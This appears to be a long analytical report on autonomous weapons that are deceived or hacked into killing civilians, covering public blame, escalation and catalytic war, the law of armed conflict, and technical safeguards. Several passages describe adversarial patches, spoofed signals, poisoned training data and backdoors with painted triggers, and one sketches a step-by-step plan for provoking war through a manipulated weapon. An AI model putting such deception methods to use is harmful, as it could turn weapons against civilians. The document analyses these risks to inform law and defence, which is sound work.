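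They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending a human pilot, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany, which are medium-sized effects. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 to 1.22 standard deviations, but on average still rated its responsibility above the middle of the scale. The total for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so replacing the pilot with a machine seems to have moved some of the responsibility to the general.

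*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports a different result. In three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, people blamed a drone's operator less for mistakenly killing civilians when the drone had more autonomy. The two findings are compatible because an operator does less as the drone becomes more autonomous, while a general still decides whether to send it. If both hold for real weapons, a government would find it easier to excuse the operator than the leaders who chose the weapon.

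People also seem to judge machines and humans by different standards. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment on a dilemma in which a drone strike might prevent a terrorist attack but kill a child. Participants blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

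Studies of civilian machines give mixed evidence about whom people blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. It also cites a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. People might therefore demand more money from a weapon's manufacturer than its share of the moral blame would suggest.

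### Does a hacking explanation reduce blame?

The closest evidence concerns self-driving cars. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 163 people in Britain a high, medium or low security rating for a car, followed by a simulated journey that ended with a malfunctioning dashboard and repeated warning sounds. They then told everyone that the cause was a cyber attack, and had them read either four favourable or four unfavourable statements about the company's response.

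Average trust in the car fell from 80 out of 100 at the start to 34 at the end, and trust in the company fell from 70 to 33. Participants who read about a poor response were more likely to agree that the company was most to blame, but the effect was modest and explained about 6% of the variation in answers after allowing for the security rating. The security rating had no significant effect on this. The quality of the response had a much larger effect on trust in the company, which ended at about 48 after a good response and 18 after a poor one. Whichever response they read about, participants tended to agree that the company could have prepared better.

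This suggests that an owner can lose trust even when everyone accepts that an attacker caused the failure. However, the experiment had no group that saw the same failure without being told about an attack, so it can't show whether the explanation reduced blame. A faulty dashboard is also very different from a bombed market. Real audiences would not have a researcher to assure them that the hack had happened.

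If people believe that the weapon was hacked, they may direct much of their anger at the hacker. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human and an AI system swapped roles in a scheme to make money by hacking bank accounts. When the AI or the human had moderate independence, participants put more blame on whichever of them did the hacking. However, the participants knew who the hacker was, and the public may not know who hacked a weapon.

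How an owner describes the deaths probably matters too. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* reports on six survey experiments by a researcher named Roblin, in which support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. A believable hacking explanation would show that the owner did not intend the deaths. But if testers had warned the owner about the flaw, as they had warned the weapons programme that corrected only one of 20 known weaknesses, people might still call the deaths foreseeable.

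A false explanation could also work. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test how people respond when politicians falsely dismiss real scandals as misinformation. The false claims won politicians more support than silence or an apology when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. Fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support.

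Video might offer less protection against a false hacking excuse than against a politician's false claim that a scandal is fake, because a government that blames hackers can admit that its weapon killed the people in the footage and dispute only the cause. On the other hand, Schiff and colleagues studied Americans' reactions to American politicians, and a dead child's parents in another country have much less reason to give the weapon's owner the benefit of the doubt.

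The philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* that describing accidental killings in American drone campaigns as "honest errors" wrongly clears the people involved of moral blame. Saying "we were hacked" could similarly hide a decision to use a weapon with known flaws near civilians, even if it were true. Whether the owner or manufacturer would also be legally liable is a separate question.

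### Catalytic war

A third party might want the victims to disbelieve the owner's claim of a hack. During the Cold War, strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third country would provoke the two superpowers into fighting each other, though many thought the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021) argues in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology is making it more plausible, and that a terrorist group might find it easier to provoke a war between nuclear powers than to acquire a nuclear weapon.

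In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons, as Johnson recounts in Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious. The incident shows that a crude deception can provoke a threat from a senior official, but a tweet is much less serious than an attack, and a public denial was enough to end the matter.

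To start a war with a manipulated weapon, a group would need to get through five steps:

1. It manipulates an armed weapon belonging to country A within range of country B. It may lack the access or skill to do more than make the weapon crash.
2. The weapon hits something that B cannot ignore. It might instead land in a field, or B's air defences might destroy it.
3. B's leaders conclude that A attacked on purpose. A could deny this over a hotline within minutes, and a single strike on a market may look too pointless to be the start of a war.
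4. B retaliates before investigators can establish what happened. Allies may urge patience, or B may fear A's response.
5. A strikes back. It might instead accept a limited retaliation because its own weapon did the killing.

If each step had a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous step had succeeded, the whole plan would work about 3% of the time. In a crisis, leaders expect an attack and have less time to think. If that raised the chances of the last three steps to 80% each, the plan would work about 13% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a group would wait for a crisis. Johnson likewise considers the danger greatest when leaders are not acting rationally.

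The missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów on 15 November 2022 shows how delay can stop this kind of escalation. Early news reports blamed Russia, which raised the possibility of a clash between Russia and NATO. Within hours, President Biden said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, given its trajectory, and the next day Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. Ukraine's president at first denied this. Nobody had planned the incident, and the allies had good radar coverage and several hours to think.

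Some weapons could leave leaders without that time. Leys considers American robots in South Korea that would attack automatically if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and would cut off contact with their commanders so that nobody could stop them. They would be meant to convince South Korea that the United States would defend it. Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set the robots off. A third party might also set them off by faking a border crossing, because no leader would have a chance to doubt the evidence or use a hotline.

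Even after the fighting starts, a government may struggle to convince the other side that it wants to stop. In Leys's scenario where no logs of the first shot survive, the United States and China destroy much of each other's communications. The United States has already sent autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships. Two weeks later the UN arranges a ceasefire, but one of the submarines cannot receive the news and sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials admit that they cannot recall the submarines, and China breaks off negotiations.

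China has to judge an American statement much like a claim of hacking, although no one hacks anything in this scenario. "We cannot control our weapon" might be true, or it might be an excuse for one more attack. The United States could have warned China about the submarines before the ceasefire began, but that would have revealed that they were there and could not be recalled. A time limit on their mission could also have prevented the sinking. A hotline would have helped only if China believed what the Americans said over it.

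### When doubt calms a crisis

Doubt about the cause can also give leaders a reason not to fight. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence system shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia says its autonomous targeting may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action against Russia. The United States does not want a war, so it treats the shootdown as a possible accident and calls for inspections and the withdrawal of the air-defence batteries. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." A claim of hacking, however, would offer someone else to blame, perhaps a state that was not involved.

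B's leaders do not have to believe such a claim for it to calm them. Let p be the chance, in their judgment, that the attack was deliberate. Let D be the cost of leaving a deliberate attack unanswered, and W the cost of retaliating over an accident or a hack. Retaliation makes sense to them only if:

pD > (1 − p)W, or equivalently p > W / (W + D)

If a mistaken war would be four times as bad as leaving a deliberate attack unanswered, the attacked state's leaders should retaliate only when they are more than 80% sure the attack was deliberate. An unproven claim of hacking that lowers their confidence from 90% to 75% would then be enough to hold them back, even though they still think the weapon's owner is probably lying. But leaving the attack unanswered becomes worse for them if they fear that restraint will invite further attacks, or if their own voters are demanding revenge. Once it is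 as bad as a mistaken war, the threshold falls to 50%, and the same claim would not change their decision.

India and Pakistan faced a real case of this kind in March 2022, when an unarmed Indian missile flew into Pakistan and damaged property without killing anyone. India kept silent for two days and then blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. In August India dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed procedures, which changed the official explanation from malfunction to human error. Pakistan's restraint did not depend on accepting the first explanation, but restraint would have been much harder if the missile had carried a warhead and hit a town.

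Leys also expects crises to be calmer when only machines are lost. Americans reacted strongly when Iran detained ten US Navy sailors in January 2016, but took little notice when China seized an American underwater drone that December. Leys imagines an American drone ramming a Chinese one to protect a piloted fighter, and thinks both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. But they might also send more drones into disputed areas because they have less to lose, which would create more chances for a clash. The argument for calmer crises assumes that only machines are lost, so it does not apply when a drone kills civilians.

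An article in War on the Rocks suggests that AI and autonomy might also help governments manage escalation. If that means giving leaders better information, it could weaken the calming effect of doubt, since a government that learns an attack was deliberate loses a convenient reason to hold back.

Leys acknowledges that leaders may hold a weapon's owner responsible even for an accident, and may retaliate to protect their credibility. Accepting an unproven excuse also shows other governments that the excuse works. A state could then attack on purpose, blame hackers and hope that its victim would rather accept the story than go to war. The victim might accept it once, but after a second strike and the same explanation, it would have more reason to suspect a deliberate attack and more to lose by doing nothing.

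## Who is legally responsible when a manipulated weapon kills civilians?

Suppose side A launches an autonomous drone to attack enemy vehicles near a town. Side B deceives the drone, and it strikes a clinic and kills patients and nurses. Three rules of the law of armed conflict bear on the case:

- Distinction: parties may attack only fighters and military objectives.
- Proportionality: parties may not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage.
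- Precautions: parties must do what is feasible to spare civilians, in defence as well as attack.

The main written source for these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The strictest duties apply only to the party that carries out an "attack", which the treaty defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". A launched the drone, but B caused it to strike the clinic. If the law does not settle which was the attacker, each can say the other should have protected the patients.

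### Did B attack the clinic?

If B hacks the drone, takes full control and flies it into the clinic, lawyers largely agree that B is the attacker. Using a false signal or printed pattern is harder to classify as an attack, because B influences the drone without controlling it, and a pattern is not violent in itself.

Lawyers have already dealt with the second difficulty in debates about cyber operations. An operation that consists only of data can be an attack if whoever carries it out can reasonably expect it to kill, injure or destroy. *Scenario 27*, a legal analysis of hacked missiles published on the website of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States among the states that also count foreseeable indirect harm.

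Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applied this reasoning to deceptions aimed at military AI in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024). Kwik classifies them by what the deceiver intends and can foresee. Applied to the clinic, the results are:

| What B does | Is it an attack by B? |
|---|---|
| Puts a pattern on the clinic's roof so that the drone classifies it as a target | Yes, an unlawful attack on civilians |
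| Makes the drone strike A's own trucks, which are parked beside the clinic | Yes, and B must weigh the expected harm to the clinic |
| Makes the drone detect nonexistent tanks around the town, so that it wastes its munitions | Yes, if B can reasonably foresee the harm |
| Makes the drone less accurate, without seeking any particular error | Yes, if B can reasonably foresee the harm |
| Hides its own vehicles from the drone | Normally no |

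Kwik illustrates the deliberate case with a fictional story in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). A vendor in an occupied town hands out turtle figurines patterned like the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle, and the occupier's automatic guns shoot the people carrying them. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupier's guns.

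The main disagreement is about a deceiver who foresees civilian deaths but does not want them. Under the Oslo Manual, a nonbinding 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, B is responsible if B chooses the drone's target or intends it to strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If B merely foresees that the drone will become indiscriminate, the attacker's duties seem to stay with A, though B may breach its general duty of care. Kwik would give B the attacker's duties in that case too. A often cannot detect the deception before the drone fires, so otherwise the only party who knows about the danger would have no duty to weigh it.

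William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, takes a narrower view. He compares deflecting a weapon to a parry, which turns a blow aside without aiming it at anyone else. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), a response to Kwik's new research project, he writes that it would be hard to call such a deflection an attack. He also expects many cases between deflection and full control to be hard to classify.

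Boothby's view suits a crew that has seconds to jam an incoming drone and no idea where it will fall. Kwik's is more convincing when B has time to plan and knows what is nearby. If B makes a drone falsely detect tanks all over a town, some of its munitions will probably hit civilians, whether or not B wants that.

The classification matters because B has to consider proportionality only if its deception is an attack. But any military operation requires constant care to spare civilians, so Kwik thinks B may not use a deception that will obviously cause a weapon to attack people indiscriminately in a crowded street.

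Timing affects what B can foresee. If B poisons the drone's training data a month before A decides where to use it, B can hardly estimate the harm to a particular clinic. If B instead builds a backdoor into the drone and later paints the trigger on the clinic's roof, B controls when and where the error happens. Kwik thinks backdoors are the type of deception most likely to count as an attack.

### Whose patients were they?

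It may also matter who controls the town. In one of CCDCOE's scenarios, a state hacks an incoming missile and steers it into a neighbourhood the state itself controls, to accuse the enemy of a war crime. CCDCOE concludes that this is not an "attack", because the violence is not directed against the adversary. Redirecting the missile is still unlawful, because it violates the right to life of the state's own residents under human rights law.

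Kwik's classification makes no such exception. If CCDCOE is right, B could deliberately cause the deaths of patients in its own clinic without committing the war crime of attacking civilians, though it might be guilty of other crimes. This seems a poor result for the people B can most easily use for propaganda.

Courts have given little guidance. Van Benthem notes in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) that when the International Criminal Court's appeals judges decided the case of the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda, they gave no unified account of what "attack" means. That case did not involve a redirected weapon.

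B may not save its own civilians by sending the drone to a clinic on A's side, either. B must take feasible steps to protect people under its control, but van Benthem and CCDCOE interpret "feasible" so that this duty does not conflict with the ban on attacking civilians. B could try to steer the drone into an empty field instead, but even that is legally awkward, because the law treats everything that is not a military objective as civilian, including an empty car park.

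### Ruses, perfidy and shields

Armies may lawfully use ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. If B only hides its trucks from A's drone, and the drone then mistakes the clinic for a target, the strike is still A's attack. Kwik compares this to a bomb that misses because of the enemy's misdirection, which is still an attack by the side that dropped it.

Suppose, however, that B has learned from a captured drone that the software attacks the next-best match when it finds no trucks. B also knows that the clinic's generator is the only other match in the area. B could then foresee that hiding the trucks would send the drone to the clinic. On Kwik's reasoning about foreseeable harm, there would be a good case for treating the deception as an attack, even though all B did was hide the trucks.

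Perfidy means falsely claiming the law's protection in order to betray an enemy who respects it, for example by pretending to surrender and then shooting. Making a clinic look like a command post is unlawful because it is an attack on civilians, but it is not perfidy, because B hides the clinic's protected status instead of claiming that status for itself. It could be perfidy if B makes the drone classify B's missile launchers as ambulances and then uses them to kill A's soldiers.

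Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Kwik thinks the rule concerns deceiving a person, because a machine merely follows its programming. The deception would be easier to call perfidy if a human operator saw the label "ambulance" and cancelled the strike. The alternative is to treat the drone as an extension of its owner's will, so that fooling the drone counts as fooling its owner. This reading could help protect patients, because if fake ambulances regularly fooled a military's drones, that military might stop programming them to spare ambulances, and patients in real ones would die.

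B's intent may also be hard to establish, because B can see that a pattern protects its launchers but not whether the drone labels them "ambulance" or fails to detect them.

Using civilians as shields means exploiting their presence to deter an attack. If B parks launchers beside the clinic for that reason, it breaks a specific ban on using medical units as shields. But if B makes the drone detect dozens of patients on the roof of an arms depot when nobody is there, Kwik is inclined to say this is not shielding, because it puts no civilians in danger. He adds that one could reasonably argue the opposite. If B does use real patients as shields, A must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

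### What did A have to do?

A is still bound by its legal duties even though B deceived the drone. Before using the drone, A had to review whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances, as Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. But a review can miss a well-hidden backdoor. Kwik would judge A more harshly if A had recklessly approved a model trained on data from unsafe sources than if a skilled enemy had got past reasonable security. Commanders may generally rely on a favourable review, but not if they see signs in the field that an enemy has compromised the weapon.

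Before and during each attack, A must take feasible precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances. These include checking the target, choosing weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancelling an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian. CCDCOE argues that they should also include protecting a weapon's control system against hacking as far as is realistic, but concedes that no state has yet explicitly acted on or endorsed this interpretation. According to Kwik, Boothby similarly concludes that armies must do everything feasible to keep weapons robust against known interference that would make them indiscriminate.

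Using a weapon with a known weakness is not automatically unlawful. Suppose A knows that false signals can push its drone 300 metres off course. Using it against warships far out at sea may be unwise, because B could make it miss. Using it against a depot 300 metres from a clinic is much harder to defend, especially if B regularly spoofs drones in the area and A has another weapon that does not depend on satellite signals. A would probably breach its duty to take precautions. If interference were so common that A could not direct the drone at a specific target, using it there could be an indiscriminate attack.

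Responsibility also depends on when the owner learned of the weakness. An owner may not be at fault for a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found, but after a written warning it has to explain why it could not repair the weapon, limit its use or keep it out of service.

Causation can complicate the case against A. Suppose A carelessly lists a school as a military target, and B diverts the drone to the clinic. In a similar missile scenario, CCDCOE attributes the deaths to the diversion, not the original mistake. It finds some support for the view that careless targeting breaches the duty to take precautions only if it leads to harm. On that view, A might not have breached that duty. But if A carelessly left unrepaired the flaw that B used, A's carelessness helped cause the deaths.

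### People as a fail-safe

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) argues that human control can prevent some of these disasters. The title refers to an experiment in which slight changes to pictures of school buses made an AI system label them as ostriches, a mistake that no person would make. In another experiment, researchers changed the lighting on a stop sign with a cheap projector, and software read it as a 30-mph speed limit sign. A human operator could be a fail-safe against errors like these.

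The safeguard works only if the operator has reliable information. Amoroso and colleagues describe software that correctly labelled a manipulated picture of a truck, but whose explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky. If an enemy could do this to a weapon, the operator might reject a sound recommendation or trust a bad one. An operator looking at a clear picture of the clinic might notice the red cross on its roof, but one who sees only a false position and the label "command post" might approve the strike.

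Amoroso and colleagues also say that no software patch can fully remove these weaknesses, because they are inherent in today's deep learning. If so, a ban on weapons with known weaknesses would cover every weapon that relies on deep learning. Instead of such a ban, they want states to make best efforts to protect these weapons and to set a high standard of human control as a precaution. They also support a proposal that weapons automatically record, for each engagement, information showing whether operators exercised the required control. Such records might help show what A's operators knew when the drone struck the clinic.

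Best efforts is a standard of conduct, so A could meet it even if the patients died. The standard is a proposed rule for states to adopt. It would add to existing duties, which require feasible precautions but do not specify what that means for adversarial attacks.

### Can a state be responsible after losing control?

Much of the debate concerns soldiers and manufacturers, but state responsibility may be easier to establish because it does not generally require proof of a guilty mind. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Intent matters only if the obligation includes it.

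A's forces chose to launch the drone, and A's officials approved it. If those decisions broke the rules on precautions or weapon reviews, A is responsible for them even if it later lost control of the drone. B is responsible for what its own forces did, even though the drone belonged to A. Both states can be responsible for the same deaths. If B is an armed group and not a state, victims can invoke state responsibility for its conduct only if that conduct is attributable to a state, but prosecutors can still charge the group's members.

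Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* applies these rules to the stray drones of 2026. It concludes that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty if its interference sent the drones there, even by accident. An unlawful use of force is harder to establish because, the article argues, force must be "against" another state, which implies a purpose, although ignoring a known risk could be enough. If our clinic were in a neutral country, B could therefore be responsible to that country even if it had not chosen the clinic as a target.

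A might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The excuse fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, though under the Commission's commentary a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith may still be excused. A could perhaps rely on that after an entirely new kind of attack, but hardly after its own testers had demonstrated the flaw.

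Some of the basic rules of war are obligations to the international community as a whole, so states other than the victims' own may also demand compliance (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The victims' families have even fewer options, because the court held in 2012 that states generally cannot be sued in foreign courts for what their armed forces do during a war.

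### The commander and the maker

War crimes generally require a guilty mind. If A's commander sent the drone after enemy trucks and had no reason to suspect a deception, the commander did not intend to attack a clinic. Crootof (2016) writes in *War Torts* that war crimes must be "willful", which can mean intentional or reckless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers think excludes recklessness. A commander who knew that B was redirecting such drones and launched another near the clinic might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the International Criminal Court's.

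Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The required elements include an underlying crime, the commander's knowledge of it and effective control over whoever committed it (Human Rights Watch, 2015). This doctrine is hard to apply to a drone, because a machine can't form criminal intent or be punished. If the drone was deceived, effective control is even harder to prove, because the enemy interfered with the commander's control.

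Manipulation can make it easier to hold someone on the other side responsible. After an ordinary malfunction, perhaps nobody intended to harm the clinic. If B's technicians put the pattern on its roof to draw the strike, they intended the harm, and their superiors may be liable for ordering or tolerating it. Prosecutors would still have to identify them and prove that the deception caused the strike. Boothby asks how criminal law would apply if B's defence were also an AI system that had diverted A's drone by itself. In that case, perhaps nobody on either side would have intended the deaths.

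The drone's maker might owe compensation for negligence even if it intended no harm. In the United States, however, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects military contractors from many claims about defective designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not. A maker that hid its knowledge of a spoofing flaw could lose this protection. If it reported the flaw and the military accepted the risk, the families would probably have no claim against it. The maker could also argue that B's deliberate act caused the deaths, and the families could reply that a weapon's maker should expect enemy interference.

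### War torts

Crootof expects autonomous weapons to do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof thinks nobody should go to prison in such cases, but that someone should pay compensation. Domestic law already separates crimes from torts, which are wrongs that require compensation. International law could likewise recognise "war torts", for which states would be liable without proof of individual guilt.

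Crootof (2022) widened the proposal in a second article, *War Torts*, to make states pay for harm caused by lawful acts too. International law currently requires states to pay reparations only for unlawful acts, so a family may receive nothing if a lawful attack accidentally kills civilians.

In the clinic case, the families could claim from A because A's drone struck the clinic, without having to prove that A had neglected a repair or even that a hack had occurred. A could then try to recover the money from B, and would also have a financial reason to fix known flaws. There is a precedent in space law, where a 1972 convention makes states liable without fault for damage that their space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite crashed there in 1978.

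But a falling satellite is usually not under an enemy's control. If A always had to pay first, B could redirect A's drones to make A lose money as well as support, and A might never recover anything from B. Making both states liable to the families, with B bearing the final cost of a deliberate deception, would reduce this problem only if B could be made to pay. States at war are also unlikely to accept unlimited liability for the civilians they harm.

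Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation is not accountability, because it neither punishes anyone nor shows that justice has been done. This is a good reason to keep criminal law alongside war torts, as Crootof intends, but it does little to justify leaving victims' families without compensation when nobody has committed a crime.

No court appears to have decided a case in which one side deceived the other's autonomous weapon into killing civilians. Courts have therefore not settled whether a deceptive pattern can be an attack, whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy, or how well a weapon's owner must secure it to protect the people it might hit. Kwik finds no binding rules specific to such deceptions, and states are still negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons.

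## What safeguards and rules address the danger?

The law leaves a weapon's owner to decide how to protect it from deception. The owner can make the weapon harder to deceive, limit what it can do when deceived, or keep a person able to stop it.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated navigation | Forged satellite signals | Replayed signals, jamming, deceived cameras |
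| Authenticated commands | Orders from anyone without the key | Stolen keys, flaws in the receiver's software |
| Cross-checking of sensors | Deception of a single sensor | Deception of several sensors at once |
| Limits on area, time and number of attacks | Harm beyond the limits, whatever the cause | Wrong attacks within the limits, tampering with the limits |
| Self-deactivation | Attacks after a set time or a detected fault | Attacks before then, enemies who trigger it on purpose |
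| Varied software | One flaw affecting the whole fleet | Flaws that the versions share |
| Adversarial testing | Flaws that testers find and makers repair | Flaws that only the enemy finds |
| Human approval | Absurd targets, if the operator has time and independent information | False pictures that also deceive the operator |

### Signals, keys and sensors

Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, has offered authentication to civilian users since 2025. Each satellite adds codes to its messages and releases the key for checking them only once it is too late for a forger to use it. The receiver can then confirm that the data came from a satellite. But the codes do not protect the signal's arrival time, so an enemy who rebroadcasts a genuine signal after a delay can still shift the calculated position. An antenna with several elements helps against this because it can distinguish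 genuine signals, which arrive from all over the sky, from a single transmitter's counterfeits, which all arrive from one direction.

Authenticated commands depend on secret keys, which drones carry over enemy territory. If a whole fleet shares one key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone could give orders to all the others. A separate key for each drone, valid for one mission, limits the damage. Authentication does not protect against an enemy who stages the scene in front of a drone's camera.

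Comparing sensors can expose some of the deceptions that authentication misses. Suppose an enemy has a 5% chance of fooling each of two sensors, and the weapon attacks only if both identify a target. If the chances are independent, the enemy fools both 0.25% of the time. If a fifth of the tricks that fool one sensor also fool the other, the figure is 1%. Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the weapon miss more real targets, since two independent sensors that each recognise 90% of them will both recognise only 81%. If the weapon instead has three independent sensors and needs any two to agree, it would recognise 97% of real targets, and the enemy would succeed about 0.7% of the time.

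These invented figures overstate the protection, since an enemy who knows the rule will target whichever two sensors are easiest to fool together. The best combinations therefore use sensors that have to be fooled in very different ways. Satellite navigation and a camera that recognises terrain make a good pair, whereas the same trick could fool two cameras running the same model.

### Limits that still work after tampering

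A limit on flight time reduces the area at risk faster than one might expect. A drone that flies at speed v for time t can reach any point within an area of:

π(vt)²

A misdirected drone flying at 150 km/h could reach any point in an area of about 2,000 square kilometres within ten minutes. In five minutes it could reach only a quarter of that area, about 500 square kilometres.

How a weapon enforces a limit matters as much as the limit itself. If the weapon uses satellite navigation to stay inside a permitted area, a false position can take it outside while its software calculates that it is still within bounds. A timer that relies on satellite signals can fail the same way. An independent clock, a small fuel tank or a mechanical lock on the munitions is much harder to defeat. If each of the 50 weapons in the earlier example had a lock that allowed one shot per flight, the compromised fleet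 could fire at most 50 munitions instead of 200, even if an intruder controlled all its software.

Self-deactivation does not need a working radio link, which is its main advantage over a remote "kill switch". A weapon might disable itself after a set time or when it detects conflicting sensor readings. The invented values used earlier put the loss of a weapon and its mission at 3 and the added harm of a compromise at 500, with one mission in a thousand ending in compromise. A device that prevented the added harm in half of these cases would save an average of 0.25 per mission, so it would be worth fitting if it wrongly disabled fewer than about one weapon in twelve. But an enemy who learned how to trigger the device could disable far more, and the owner would then be tempted to switch the device off.

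The CCW, the treaty under which states are discussing autonomous weapons, already sets a numerical standard for mines, which are a similar device. Its 1996 rules require at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Testers can measure ordinary failures against this standard, but the risk of tampering is harder to quantify because an enemy may deliberately target the self-destruct mechanism.

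### Varied software

If an owner divides 200 weapons equally among four versions of the software, a flaw in one version exposes 50 weapons instead of all 200. Suppose an enemy has a 0.1% chance of exploiting each version, independently of the others. The chance of at least one compromise rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%, while the average number of compromised weapons stays at 0.2. Incidents become more likely, but an incident that compromises all 200 weapons becomes far less likely.

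Programs written by different people can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification and ran their programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than if their errors had been independent. Image models that learn from the same pictures may also share weaknesses. Reifschneider's patches hid far fewer drone boats when the software used a different type of model from the one the patches were designed for. Using different types of model therefore seems to weaken such an attack considerably without stopping it.

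### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. Its researchers published a library of attacks and defences, a test platform called Armory, and APRICOT, a collection of more than a thousand photographs of printed adversarial patches in real surroundings. In 2024 DARPA was passing the results to the Pentagon's AI office. These tools let engineers compare defences under the same conditions, but they do not show that any weapon in service can resist a determined enemy.

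Researchers have often overestimated defences against adversarial examples. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues defeated thirteen recently published defences by designing a separate attack for each. Most of the inventors had already tried to test their defences against tailored attacks. A military that tests its weapons only against a standard list of patterns could easily overestimate its defences too.

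DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a team that attacks complete military systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team would combine adversarial patterns with hacking and electronic warfare, as an enemy probably would. These attacks should provide much better evidence than photographs, but DARPA does not appear to have published any success rates from SABER.

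Tests also become outdated when a weapon moves to a new place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says in an April 2026 paper that the Pentagon's Maven software had been trained mostly on images of the Middle East. It was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of that country. A model that has passed its tests in one region may need to be tested again in another, against new deceptions.

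### Can an operator catch a false target?

Scharre argued for human approval because people can reject a senseless order. He also thought approval would often take little time, since the weapon could still steer itself and the operator would only have to authorise the target.

Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that a person should approve targets, but argues that a person who merely supervises will rarely stop a mistake. People tend to trust automated recommendations too much, which is called automation bias, and they check less when they are short of time. The group cites a 2004 paper by the engineer Missy Cummings that advised against high levels of automation in military command because of this bias. It also cites the second Patriot shootdown, which human supervision failed to prevent.

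Automation bias is partly a reasonable response to a machine that is usually right. Suppose one recommendation in a thousand is false, and a careful operator rejects half of the false ones but also 5% of the sound ones. About a hundred real targets then escape for each false one the operator stops. Commanders will probably tell the operator to reject fewer recommendations.

The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The group says people need about three seconds to gain a minimal grasp of a situation, and that their understanding improves little after about seven. One of its sources is a laboratory study of people in automated cars, but their task is much simpler than deciding whether a distant vehicle is a lawful target.

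This proposal would have done little in the cases that inspired it. According to the group, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. If the inquiry was right, a five-second rule would have changed nothing. The proposal also exempts defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, which presumably include Patriot. The group says the five seconds are necessary for good judgment but don't guarantee it, and that operators also need training and a display that shows the basis for each recommendation.

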